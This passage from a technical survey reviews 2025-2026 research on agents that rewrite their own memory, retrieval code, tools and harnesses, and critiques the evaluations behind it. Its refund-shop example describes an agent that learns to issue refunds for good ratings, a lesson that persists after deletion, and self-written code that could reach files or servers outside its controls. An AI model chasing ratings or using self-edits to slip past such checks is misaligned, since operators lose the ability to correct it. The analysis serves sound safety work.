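About two-thirds of the shift survived, but the reason may be innocent. The agent may have remembered that its users wanted quick, decisive answers and kept giving them.

Tallam's second experiment avoided this problem by using 50 memories on unrelated technical subjects, all written in advance. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered ten security questions three times under four conditions. Instead of asking a judge, Tallam measured how far each answer was from the original agent's answer to the same question. The more informative of two measures converts both answers into vectors, a and b, that represent their meaning, and calculates

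d = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 0 | 0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Edited description, 50 memories | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Original description restored, 50 memories | 0.149 | 0.145 |

For each question, Tallam divided the restored agent's distance by the distance of the edited agent with memories. The ratio averaged 0.78 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Taken at face value, this means about four-fifths of the change remained.

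That reading is too strong, because the zeros in the table come from comparing the original answers with themselves. Any change to the prompt is likely to change an answer's wording, which adds some distance even if the advice stays the same. The measure cannot distinguish an agent that has kept its new habits from one that gives its old advice in different words. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the restored agent was further from the original than the agent with the edited description and no memories.

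A more basic problem is that, as Tallam describes the design, the 50 memories were the same whether or not anyone had edited the description. The restored agent received its original description and 50 unrelated entries, but nothing from the edited period. Its distance from the original reflects the effect of adding those entries to the prompt, not a lasting effect of the edit. Tallam acknowledges that the pilot cannot distinguish persistence caused by memories from a general effect of changing the prompt, and planned a larger study with more controls.

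The answer lengths are easier to interpret. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 1,580 characters originally and 575 with the restored description and the memories. The memories were short answers to technical questions, and the model seems to have copied their brevity. So even memories about unrelated subjects can change how an agent answers.

### What a memory-only permission rules out

Restricting the shop's agent to editing its memories still keeps it from changing the payment check, the log or the gate, as long as saved scripts run in isolation. The shop can also reset the agent completely by restoring the entire memory store from an earlier copy. The model again receives the input it would have received then, and it should behave as it did before, apart from randomness and changes in the outside world.

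An agent restricted to editing its memories can still do anything it already has permission to do. The 200-euro limit, for example, does not block a thousand 150-euro refunds to customers who were not entitled to them. The shop could try to catch such a habit early by testing new behavioural rules before the agent acts on them.

Saved tools are another gap, since they count as stored content. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks in which a tool written for a harmless first task could be reused in a riskier second one. For example, an agent might write a tool to unpack archives and later use it on an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, because the tool was flawed or the agent used it without a necessary check. It is unclear how much reuse added to the risk, since an agent writing new code might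 have made the same mistake.

Engineers would prefer to delete the one bad entry, because a full reset discards everything useful that the agent has learned since the copy, but deleting the entry may not remove its effects. Suppose the shop's agent stores the lesson "offer a refund early, customers rate it highly" and acts on it for three weeks. Each refund adds a record with a good rating, and the nightly job merges some of these records into new notes about kettles, toasters and late deliveries. If an engineer deletes the original lesson, these notes remain, and the next night's job may produce the same lesson again. Some customers will also have come to expect refunds. The effects on memory are inferred from how consolidation works, since none of the experiments above tested what happens after a single entry is deleted.

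To clean up properly, the engineer would need to know which notes came from which others. Current memory systems often track this poorly. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, Ding and Wu (2026) tested six systems on 56 short histories in which facts changed or sources contradicted each other. Overall accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 88.4%. Most systems did better on a fact's current value than on its source, the values that had conflicted with it, or the order of the changes.

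The shop's engineers could change the harness to record the sources of every merged note, which the agent could not do itself because it can edit only its memories. They would also need a log of which memories the model had read before each refund. The bad lesson may have led to a refund, and the refund to a note about a satisfied customer that repeats none of the lesson's wording.

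## Letting agents rewrite retrieval and consolidation

To record the sources of its merged notes, the shop's agent would only need permission to change its memory code. It could then change how it stores, retrieves and consolidates notes, while its tools, its prompt rules, the payment check and the gate stayed as the engineers wrote them. Researchers have built systems with roughly this permission. In some, an edit can change only the value of a setting, and in others it can replace the whole memory design. Allowing broader changes has not reliably produced better agents.

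### Settings only

*EVOLVEMEM* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model adjusts the settings of the retrieval code but doesn't change the code itself. The code searches memory by keyword, by similarity of meaning, and by the people and places a note mentions. Some settings control how many notes each search returns and how the code combines the three rankings. Others switch on extra steps, such as splitting a complicated question into simpler ones. These are all configuration changes, because engineers wrote the code behind every setting.

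Each setting has limits. A search may return 3 to 30 notes, the model may see 6 to 30 of them, and the weight of each search must lie between 0.1 and 2.5. The system moves any proposed value back inside its range. The settings change in a loop of four steps:

1. **Evaluate.** The agent answers a set of questions. The system logs each question with the agent's answer, the correct answer, the score and the notes used.
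2. **Diagnose.** A model reads the log and looks for causes, such as retrieving notes about the wrong person.
3. **Propose.** The same model names the settings to change and their new values.
4. **Guard.** If the score fell by more than one point since the previous round, the system returns to the best settings so far. If the score has moved by less than half a point for two rounds, it changes some settings at random. Otherwise it applies the proposal.

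Liu, Ye and colleagues tested the loop on LoCoMo, a benchmark with 1,986 questions about ten long conversations. It measures F1, the overlap between the words of an answer and those of the correct answer:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

P is the share of the answer's words that appear in the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the agent produced. With GPT-4o, F1 rose from 30.5% to 54.3% over seven rounds, starting from a deliberately weak baseline that used only keyword search. The published stopping rule doesn't match this run. Read literally, it ends the loop once a round gains less than half a point, so the run should have stopped after round two, when F1 fell from 35.8% to 34.8%.

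A bigger problem is that 54.3% is probably not a held-out result. The diagnosing model reads the correct answers, and the reported score covers every question in the benchmark. Liu, Ye and colleagues don't mention setting aside any questions for a final test, so the loop apparently tuned its settings on the same questions that produced the score. A few dozen settings cannot store 1,986 answers, but they can be tuned to the kinds of question a benchmark asks. For example, one switch removes people's names from a search, which helps with LoCoMo's trick questions that swap one name for another.

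Liu, Ye and colleagues also tried the LoCoMo settings unchanged on another benchmark, MemBench. They report 54.3% there too. Two of the four rival memory systems scored higher, at 57.1%. The rivals' scores fit a test of 28 questions, which cannot produce a score of 54.3%, so this figure may come from a different sample. Further tuning on MemBench raised the score to 79.2%.

The three settings that the paper says the loop newly discovered were already on/off switches in the paper's own list of permitted settings, and the diagnosis prompt recommends two of them by name. The loop only chose from options its designers wrote, which makes the discovery less impressive but is a good sign for control. The designers' retrieval methods may also account for most of the gain. Removing "self-evolution" lowered the score by only 2.0 points, although the paper doesn't define what remained in that test.

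### Choosing how to consolidate

An agent can also consolidate its memories by choosing from a fixed set of operations. *EvoDisco* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) stores an agent's memory as a network of notes joined by labelled links. A small neural network learns which of four operations to apply, and where. It can write a general note that covers several related ones, split an overloaded note, link notes that belong together, or relabel the links along a chain, for instance from "precedes" to "causes". In the shop, splitting might turn one long note on returns into a note for each type of product.

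After each operation, the system computes

U = αΔQ − βΔC.

ΔQ is the change in how strongly earlier queries activate their three best-matching notes, ΔC is the change in the network's complexity, and α and β are weights. The formula doesn't measure whether the agent's answers were right. An operation that tied the thirty-day note more firmly to customers' questions would therefore raise U. The system also keeps every change regardless of its score and uses U only to train later choices. It has no rollback, even though splitting a note can replace the original.

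It still worked well on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. After learning from 3,553 tasks with GPT-5-mini, the agent solved 124 of 140 held-out tasks, compared with 74 without memory. An agent that stored notes without any of the four operations solved 115, and one that always wrote general notes solved 120, so most of the gain did not depend on learning how to choose. On three other benchmarks, the system beat the best rival memory by at most two tasks.

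The learned choices also transferred poorly. When Liu, Kang and colleagues trained the network on ALFWorld and reused it on other benchmarks, success was 2.0 to 4.4 points lower than when they trained it on the new benchmark. On two of the three benchmarks, the agent did worse than with no memory.

### One component at a time

An agent that chooses from a menu of settings is limited to the options its designers thought of. If the shop's retrieval code has no setting for superseded notes, the agent has to write code to make a newer note outrank an older one on the same subject.

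*MemScope* keeps such edits small. Its repair model runs when accuracy falls more than five points below the best earlier pass over the same tasks. It may change how the code ranks, filters and formats notes, but it may not replace most of the program. Before a patch takes effect, automatic checks confirm, for example, that the code loads and a sample retrieval runs. They don't measure whether the agent performs better. The system measures that on later tasks and records the result for the next repair.

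The median edit changed 16.5 lines in a program of about 369. In one run, a patch raised the similarity a note needed for retrieval from 0.7 to 0.8, to keep out irrelevant notes. That excluded too much, so a later patch lowered the threshold to 0.75. A settings-only system could have made both changes. In another run, the repair model left the code unchanged because the agent had failed some tasks after receiving the right guidance.

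On 70 xBench questions, the repaired code raised the number of correct answers from 49 to 55 with DeepSeek V3.2 and from 50 to 53 with Kimi K2.7 Code. With DeepSeek, eight answers changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. With Kimi, the counts were seven and four. If the repairs made no difference, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. The ALFWorld result is much stronger, with success on 48 of 67 unseen tasks instead of 34. One repair may explain part of this gain. When no note matched, the original code gave the agent unrelated old advice, while the repaired code gave it nothing.

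*MemCodex* (Wang and Liu, 2026) limits each edit by function instead of by size. The agent's memory has four layers: the original conversation, summaries, dated facts and skills. Each layer has the same five functions, which decide what to admit, what to keep searchable, what to pass up to the next layer, how to rank notes, and whether to stop or search a more detailed layer. One edit may rewrite one function of one layer, or switch a layer on or off. The surrounding software keeps the original conversation unaltered and requires every derived note to cite the passages it came from, a record the shop's engineers lacked.

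The first edit the system accepted on LoCoMo dealt with a fault much like the shop's. A stale summary could end a search before the agent reached the original conversation, so the model rewrote the function that controls when a search stops. The edit raised accuracy on the search questions from 63.6% to 66.9%.

Wang and Liu ran the search on 20% of each benchmark's questions and kept the test questions out of it. Across four benchmarks, average test accuracy rose from 56.8% to 60.8% with Qwen3.5-27B and from 58.5% to 61.1% with GPT-5.4-mini. Scores on the search questions can overstate a system's improvement. On LoCoMo, scores rose by 5.8 points on the search questions but only 3.7 on the test questions, even though the gate included a statistical test.

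Wang and Liu then varied how much one edit could change, with the same starting design and 64 proposals each time:

| What one edit may change | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.8% |
| A choice among ready-made functions | 58.3% |
| One function | 60.8% |
| One whole layer | 57.2% |
| Every layer | 56.7% |

This is the most direct evidence on how much freedom is useful, and it favours writing new code in small pieces. But validity checks rejected 41 of the 64 whole-layer proposals, against nine of the 64 single-function ones, which left far fewer large edits that could improve the score. The proposals came from a fairly small model that was called once per proposal and could not fix its mistakes. *M⋆* (2026), which has a coding agent write a memory program for each kind of task, sends failed programs back with their error messages and discards them only after several attempts.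 A stronger proposer and a repair step might narrow the gap between small and large edits.

### The whole memory design

*MemEvolve* lets a model redesign all four memory operations, using two nested loops. In the inner loop, each candidate design fills its memory while working through 60 tasks, and the system records success, cost and time. In the outer loop, the system ranks the candidates on these three measures, using success to break ties, and keeps the best. A model then studies that candidate's failures and writes three variants of it. Each round uses 40 new tasks and 20 from the previous round, which makes rounds easier to compare. Three rounds of three variants require 540 runs of the agent.

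One search started from a design that could not take in new experience. The first winning design used a model to filter out irrelevant notes during retrieval. By the third round, the design also saved reusable tools and regularly maintained its memory.

The comparison below uses the Flash-Searcher agent with GPT-5-mini, the same set-up in which seven fixed memory designs had failed to deliver consistent gains.

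| Benchmark | No memory | MemEvolve | Extra correct answers | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 69.09% | 73.33% | 7 of 165 | 505 → 693 |
| xBench | 69% | 74% | 5 of 100 | 523 → 773 |
| WebWalkerQA | 71.18% | 74.71% | 6 of 170 | 252 → 332 |

On GAIA, correct answers rose from 114 to 121. Chance could explain any one of these gains, but it is less likely to explain all three. The cost per task fell or stayed about the same, but the agent took 32% to 48% longer, which would matter to a customer waiting for a reply.

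GAIA also may not have been a clean test. According to the main text, the results came from a design developed on TaskCraft, a separate set of generated tasks, but the appendix lists GAIA's easiest level among the tasks used in the search. Only two of the seven extra answers came from that level, so reusing those tasks cannot explain most of the gain.

Transfer to other models is better evidence that the search found something useful. The design developed with GPT-5-mini helped Kimi K2 answer 29 more WebWalkerQA questions correctly, raising its score from 52.35% to 69.41%, although it gained only two correct answers on xBench. With DeepSeek V3.2, the agent answered 12 more GAIA questions correctly. The design also helped other agent programs. Its developers do not expect it to carry over to very different work, such as controlling a household robot.

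*MemPro* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes about as far as this permission allows. It treats everything from building memories to retrieving them as one program, keeps a tree of working versions, and lets an agent pick a promising version, diagnose its failures and edit it. Wang and Liu reran MemPro and MemEvolve under their own protocol. With Qwen3.5-27B, MemPro averaged 55.2% and MemEvolve 54.7%. Giving the model up to 32,000 tokens of history scored 53.6%, and Wang and Liu's own design scored 56.8% before any search. The comparison comes from a competitor, but it suggests that a good human design can outperform an unrestricted search that starts from a weaker one.

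### What a fixed interface limits

Even systems that replace the whole memory design usually require the new code to fit a fixed interface, a short list of functions that the rest of the harness calls. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) presents ALMA, in which a model writes complete memory designs in Python. The agent uses each design through two main functions, one to update memory and one to retrieve from it. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) requires the same two functions and allows a third, which arranges the retrieved notes for the prompt.

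A fixed interface between the memory code and the rest of the agent makes memory designs easy to swap and compare. It also keeps an edit to the memory program from rewriting the payment code, as long as the model has no permission to edit other files. However, the interface does not restrict what the new code does when it runs. A Python function that retrieves notes can also open a file or contact a server if its environment allows it, so new memory code needs the same isolation as a saved script.

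Even when retrieval code runs in isolation, the text it returns still goes into the prompt, and nothing in the interface requires that text to come from memory. A bad edit could insert a made-up refund policy into the prompt for every ticket, and the payment check would stop only the refunds above its limit.

Rules about the memory itself can narrow this gap. Wang and Liu's software ties every derived note to its source passages, so engineers can trace a claim back to the conversation behind it. *MemScope*, by contrast, instructs its repair model not to write benchmark answers into the code, but the automatic checks it lists do not test for violations.

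### Fixed and changed procedures compared

Measuring what mechanism-level changes add requires comparing two agents that use the same model on the same tasks and accumulate notes, but have different memory procedures. Four of the systems allow this comparison. The table omits EvolveMem because its tuning and test questions apparently overlap.

| System and tasks | Model | Fixed procedures | Changed procedures | Gain in points |
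|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoDisco, ALFWorld | GPT-5-mini | 85.7% | 88.6% | 2.9 |
| MemScope, xBench | DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.0% | 78.6% | 8.6 |
| MemScope, xBench | Kimi K2.7 Code | 71.4% | 75.7% | 4.3 |
| MemScope, ALFWorld | DeepSeek V3.2 | 50.7% | 71.6% | 20.9 |
| MemCodex, four benchmarks | Qwen3.5-27B | 56.8% | 60.8% | 4.0 |
| MemCodex, four benchmarks | GPT-5.4-mini | 58.5% | 61.1% | 2.6 |
| MemEvolve, three benchmarks | GPT-5-mini | 70.8% | 74.0% | 3.2 |

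EvoDisco is compared with a fixed procedure that uses the best single operation, and MemEvolve with Voyager, which had the most correct answers of the seven fixed designs across the three benchmarks. Voyager got 308 of 435 right, and MemEvolve got 322. Picking the best fixed option after seeing the results slightly favors the fixed procedures in both comparisons.

Changing the procedures helped in every row, usually by a modest three to nine points. These gains are probably overestimates, because each system's developers ran the tests. The gain seems to depend more on what was wrong with the original procedures than on how much freedom the agent had. The largest gain came from small patches to a design that gave the agent irrelevant advice. *MemScope* also tested an existing ALMA design on the same 67 ALFWorld tasks. That design solved 45, three fewer than the patched program.

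### Before deployment or during use

Most of these searches ran before deployment or in similar conditions. EvolveMem tunes its settings offline, on questions with known answers. MemCodex and MemEvolve search on one set of tasks and freeze the winning design before the test. MemScope looks more like live use because it patches its code between batches of tasks while keeping the notes gathered so far, but it planned five passes over the same 30 development tasks, and the final tests used the finished code.

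The shop could copy this arrangement without letting its live agent change any code. It could replay old tickets overnight, and an engineer could read the winning patch before shipping it. The evidence above supports this approach much more strongly than letting an agent rewrite its retrieval code between customers.

Live changes raise problems that a replay avoids. The shop learned of its mistake a week late, and by then the agent might have changed its code several times. No two days bring the same tickets, so MemScope's trigger, which compares repeated passes over the same tasks, would have nothing to compare. Changes to memory and retrieval also interfere with each other, since retrieval determines which notes get used and so which get feedback. *CoEvo-Mem* (2026) addresses this by alternating between adjusting retrieval with the notes fixed and updating the notes with retrieval fixed.

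EvoDisco comes closest to learning in deployment, since it reorganises memory during the first 80% of a single pass through the tasks. It is also the system that keeps every change regardless of its score. It can only choose among four operations that people wrote, so its results provide little evidence about agents that write new code while deployed.

MemCodex and MemEvolve gave each new design an empty memory, and MemScope did the same in its final comparisons. None of the three measured how rewritten code performs on notes that an earlier version had stored. In the shop, a rule that ranks notes by date would be useless for any note that the old code stored without a date.

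## Letting agents rewrite prompts, tools and control flow

The shop could prevent the wrong answer about the coffee machine without changing the agent's memory. It could add a tool that fetches the current returns policy and have the harness call that tool before the model answers any question about a return. To make this repair itself, the agent would need permission to edit its tools, prompts and control flow (the rules that determine which step comes next). Much of the research on letting agents make such edits uses programming agents, because tests can check their work automatically and editing a harness is itself a programming task.

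### An archive of coding agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with one simple coding agent. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for shell commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. From this agent they grew an archive of versions over 80 rounds, each with four steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** A program picks an agent from the archive at random. High-scoring agents have better odds, and agents that already have many working children have worse odds, but every agent keeps some chance.
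2. **Edit.** The parent's test logs go to a model, which proposes one new feature. The parent then writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
3. **Test.** The child attempts ten programming tasks. Children that do well enough attempt more.
4. **Keep or discard.** The child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit code.

A child can enter the archive with a lower score than its parent, so the archive can keep a change that helps only later, like the logging edit that Zhou and colleagues imagine. On one benchmark, the best agent's lineage includes two such drops. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed the archive and always edited the latest version, one bad edit made later progress harder. A company could use such an archive and still apply a stricter rule to the version that serves customers.

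The agents could not edit everything. People wrote the program that maintained the archive and chose the parents, and it stayed fixed throughout.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These figures are now out of date. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.0% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.8 with a harness that had not been improved by search.

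Scores rose 24 points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search and 16.5 points on the full benchmark, so some of the progress was specific to those tasks. But much of it carried over to new work. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the initial agent's score, without having seen a Polyglot task. The evolved harness also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, success on SWE-bench rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. In the original harness, that newer model had done no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the crude tools limited both models.

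Some of the edits were ordinary engineering, such as letting the agent view selected lines of a file and replace part of the text instead of the whole file. Others made the agent attempt each task several times and had a model pick the best solution. The extra attempts use more compute, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not test how well the initial agent would do with the same number of attempts.

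### Editing the proposer

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people also wrote the procedure that turns test logs into a proposed feature, so an agent could get better at carrying out proposals but could not change how they were generated. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) puts the part that proposes changes and the part that does the task into one program and lets the agent edit all of it. In the main experiments, the evaluator and the method for choosing parent agents stayed fixed.

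On Polyglot, this did about as well as the original system. The more interesting tests were outside programming, where skill at the task doesn't help an agent edit its own code. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a simulated robot's movements during training. The search used a walking task, and in the final test the robot had to raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs.

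| System | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, built for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed proposer | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The paper-review column exaggerates the improvement. The initial agent scored zero because it didn't answer in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. For comparison, an existing AI reviewer scored 0.630. The advantage over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant in either column, though five runs can reveal only large differences. Hyperagents therefore saved people the work of adapting the system, but may not have produced better agents than people could.

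The strongest evidence that the proposer itself improved comes from a third task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues froze proposers that had evolved on the first two tasks and gave each 50 rounds to improve the initial agent. The median gain was 0.620, while the original proposer made no gain in the same number of rounds. Chen, Zhu and Zheng had found this kind of controlled comparison to be rare.

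The evolved proposers had acquired useful habits. One kept a table of scores by version and notes on what had gone wrong. According to one note, a revision meant to correct an overly harsh reviewer had made it too lenient, and it now accepted 94% of papers.

Starting from the evolved agents seems to help the system improve sooner more than it raises the final score. With 200 rounds and an editable proposer, the system reached 0.640 from the evolved agents and 0.610 from scratch, a difference that chance could explain. The grading agent also started at zero because of a formatting failure. When the search started from a competent grader, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. That four-point gain is a better guide to what a company with a working agent might expect.

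### Small edits with a regression test

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) kept the proposer and the gate fixed and limited the agent to small changes at marked places in its harness. The agent's own model proposes the edits, without help from a stronger model.

The loop begins with failures. The system runs the agent on a set of visible tasks and groups the failures by what went wrong and which behaviour caused it. Two timeouts belong together only if the agent was doing the same unhelpful thing in both. The model then writes several different edits, each aimed at one group. A gate tests every edit on the visible tasks and on a second set, whose logs the model never sees. If Δv and Δh are the changes in the number of successes on the visible and hidden tasks, the gate accepts an edit when

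Δv ≥ 0, Δh ≥ 0 and max(Δv, Δh) > 0.

The system merges the accepted edits into the next version. Most surviving edits were modest. With the model MiniMax M2.5, the harness included instructions to create the required output file early, and to stop and reconsider after 50 tool messages. With GLM-5, it included an instruction to make sure newly installed tools stayed available from one command to the next.

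The researchers tested the loop on 64 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The percentages are consistent with a hidden set of 21 tasks, each attempted twice.

| Model | Visible tasks | Hidden tasks | Extra successes on hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% → 50.0% | 40.5% → 61.9% | 9 in 42 attempts |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% → 36.0% | 23.8% → 38.1% | 6 in 42 attempts |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% → 57.0% | 42.9% → 57.1% | 6 in 42 attempts |

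Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call the hidden tasks "held-out", but the gate used them to choose the edits. An edit that got lucky on those 21 tasks was more likely to be kept, so the final score partly reflects luck. The gain of six successes in 42 attempts is also only about 1.4 standard errors, even before allowing for this selection. The researchers report that all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks improved on both sets of tasks, but that result is likely when the gate rejects every measured decline.

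Luck cannot explain the largest gains, though. On AppWorld, which tests work across several applications, GLM-5's success rate on the 90 hidden tasks rose from 41.1% to 77.8%. But the starting harness was deliberately bare, which left many easy improvements to find.

### Overfitting to familiar tasks

A search that tries many harnesses on the same tasks and keeps the best one will partly select for luck. It will also favour edits that help only on those tasks (overfitting). The useful measure is therefore the score on tasks that had no influence on the search.

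Xia and colleagues compared four earlier methods with their own, RRSI, which tries to prevent overfitting. RRSI limits how many edits a proposal can combine and lowers that limit during the search. A critic rejects proposals that would help only on the benchmark used for the search, and a pruner removes changes that have little effect or cost too much. The researchers ran all five methods on tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, with the same number of candidates for each. They then tested the results on new Harvey LAB tasks and three other benchmarks of professional work. Two of the earlier methods come from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) and *HarnessX* (2026). The table shows gains in points over the starting harness.

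| Method | Tasks used in the search | New tasks, same benchmark | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +3.6 | +2.3 | +0.9 |
| HarnessX | +2.4 | +2.2 | 0.0 |
| TTHE | +1.7 | +1.6 | −1.7 |
| Agentic Harness Engineering | +1.3 | +1.8 | −0.5 |
| RRSI | +1.1 | +2.3 | +3.9 |

RRSI gained less on the tasks used in the search than on any of the other benchmarks, where its gains ranged from 3.5 to 4.7 points. Removing its restrictions raised the score on the search tasks by another 2.3 points but eliminated nearly all of the gain on the other benchmarks.

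Xia and colleagues treat the last column as the real test, but the middle column, which covers new tasks of a familiar kind, may matter more to a company. The appliance shop doesn't need a harness that also works for a law firm. All five methods gained about two points in the middle column, so they had learned something beyond the individual tasks. But the last column becomes relevant if the shop's work changes, as it did when the returns policy changed.

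Gains on programming tasks show a similar drop outside the benchmark used in the search. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, RRSI raised the score by 14.1 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which the search had used, but the same harness gained only 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains were 6.0 and 1.8 points. *ModularRSI* (2026) used a different method, evolving harnesses on a separate set of tasks, and also found modest gains. When those tasks resembled the benchmark being tested, the harnesses gained 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 3.0 on SWE-bench Verified. The gains were about two points when the tasks resembled the other benchmark.

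*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) was a broader test with a less encouraging result. It arranged tasks by how far they were from the search conditions and found that existing methods' gains were inconsistent across these distances.

### More attempts or a better harness

An agent can also score higher by using more computing time on each task. RRSI used less than its rivals, but its final harness still used 2.42 million tokens per task, 55% more than the starting harness. If the starting harness could have improved as much with the same extra tokens, the search would have added little.

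*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing four methods on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, giving each method five attempts per task. The first made five independent attempts and chose the best. The second repeatedly revised a single solution. The third, based on Agentic Harness Engineering, used the attempts on five versions of a shared harness, and the fourth edited the harness separately for each task. The percentages below are averages over two runs with each of three models.

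| Method | Without correctness tests | With correctness tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of the solution | 69.3% | 76.9% |
| Evolving one shared harness | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Editing the harness for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Five plain attempts did best in both columns, but in the second column the benchmark's own tests picked the winning attempt, so only the best of the five counted.

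The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the shared harness. A company pays for a harness search once and can use the result on thousands of tickets, while making five attempts costs five times as much on every ticket. The shop also can't issue a customer's refund five times and keep the best attempt. For a deployed agent, it matters more whether the finished harness does better on new tasks when it gets one attempt at each.

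Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested that too. They used 45 tasks for the search, ten to choose the best version and 34 for the final test. The average score was 63.2% both before and after the search, and no model's result changed by more than about one attempt in 68. A test this small could miss a real gain of a few points, but the result is hard to reconcile with the "strong cross-task and cross-model generalization" that *Agentic Harness Engineering* reports. However, Wang, Zhu and colleagues switched off the part of that system that looks for good harnesses elsewhere, to measure only what the agent learned from its own feedback.

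Some newer benchmarks test the ability to build harnesses. In *HarnessDev* (Wu and colleagues, 2026), the model must create a working harness and then improve it. This measures the skill more directly than a score under a harness that people supplied. However, *Doc2Harness* (2026) points out that such benchmarks can again confuse better design with more search if they judge a harness by how many tasks it solves.

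The main studies differ in how well they guard against these problems:

| Study | Final test on separate tasks | Equal computing budgets | Protection against chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hyperagents* | Yes | Same number of rounds for each method | Five runs |
| *Self-Harness* | No, the gate used both sets | Same limits before and after, no comparison with extra attempts | Two attempts per task |
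| *RRSI* | Yes, including other benchmarks | Same number of candidates, but more tokens per task than the original | Gate that allows for noise |
| Lin and colleagues | Each task scored before the proposer saw it | Same budget for each pair of models | Three proposers per agent, best result reported |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | Yes, in one experiment | Yes | Two runs |

### Where rewriting tools helped most

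Wang, Zhu and colleagues suspected that Terminal-Bench was the wrong benchmark for finding gains. Models already do well on it with a single tool, so the remaining failures may have little to do with the harness. They therefore tried 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, in which the agent gets no instructions and must discover the rules by playing. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with a person. Each version of the agent was limited to 2,000 actions, and the versions differed in what the agent could edit while playing.

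| What the agent could edit | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its memory | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its memory, skills, tools and hooks | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Hooks are code that runs automatically at set points in the agent's loop. This experiment comes unusually close to comparing a memory-only permission with a wider one, which raised scores by 18 points for one model and 12 for the other. The agents wrote tools for comparing successive screens and marking routes. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 1.5 when it could edit only its memory and 100 when it could edit everything. In another, its score fell from 27.9 to 4.1 with the wider permission.

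Part of the extra gain may come from the skills, which count as stored content if a fixed procedure loads them. The test conditions also favored editing. The games returned detailed feedback throughout, and each edit had to help only with the current game. The researchers counted the best score reached, so a bad edit made after a high score could leave the result unchanged. On five longer strategy and simulation games, editing the harness raised the average by 6.4 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.9 for GPT-5.4, and most of those edits were to memory.

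### Which models gain most

To benefit from a better harness, a model needs room to improve and the ability to use what the harness provides. Lin and colleagues, who had measured how often models load and follow stored skills, also compared how much six models gained when another model updated their harness. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (use of software tools) and SkillsBench (work that relies on saved skills). Each cell gives the gain in points, followed by the original success rate.

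| Model | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +4.4 (from 3.6%) | +1.0 (from 3.6%) | +5.8 (from 0.0%) |
| Qwen3-235B | +19.3 (from 20.7%) | +4.3 (from 25.0%) | +1.1 (from 4.7%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +15.8 (from 26.2%) | +7.0 (from 28.0%) | +7.0 (from 0.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +2.4 (from 66.0%) | +3.6 (from 42.4%) | +15.1 (from 5.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.8 (from 73.2%) | +3.2 (from 54.0%) | +3.5 (from 24.4%) |
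| Claude Opus 4.6 | +2.6 (from 74.2%) | +3.6 (from 61.0%) | +5.8 (from 25.6%) |

Lin and colleagues conclude that models of middling ability gain most, because the strongest already solve most of the tasks they can and the weakest make poor use of stored skills. The SWE-bench results fit this explanation well, but the other two columns fit it less well. Qwen3-235B, for example, gained most on SWE-bench but least on SkillsBench. Each figure is also for the best of three proposers, so it somewhat overstates the typical gain.

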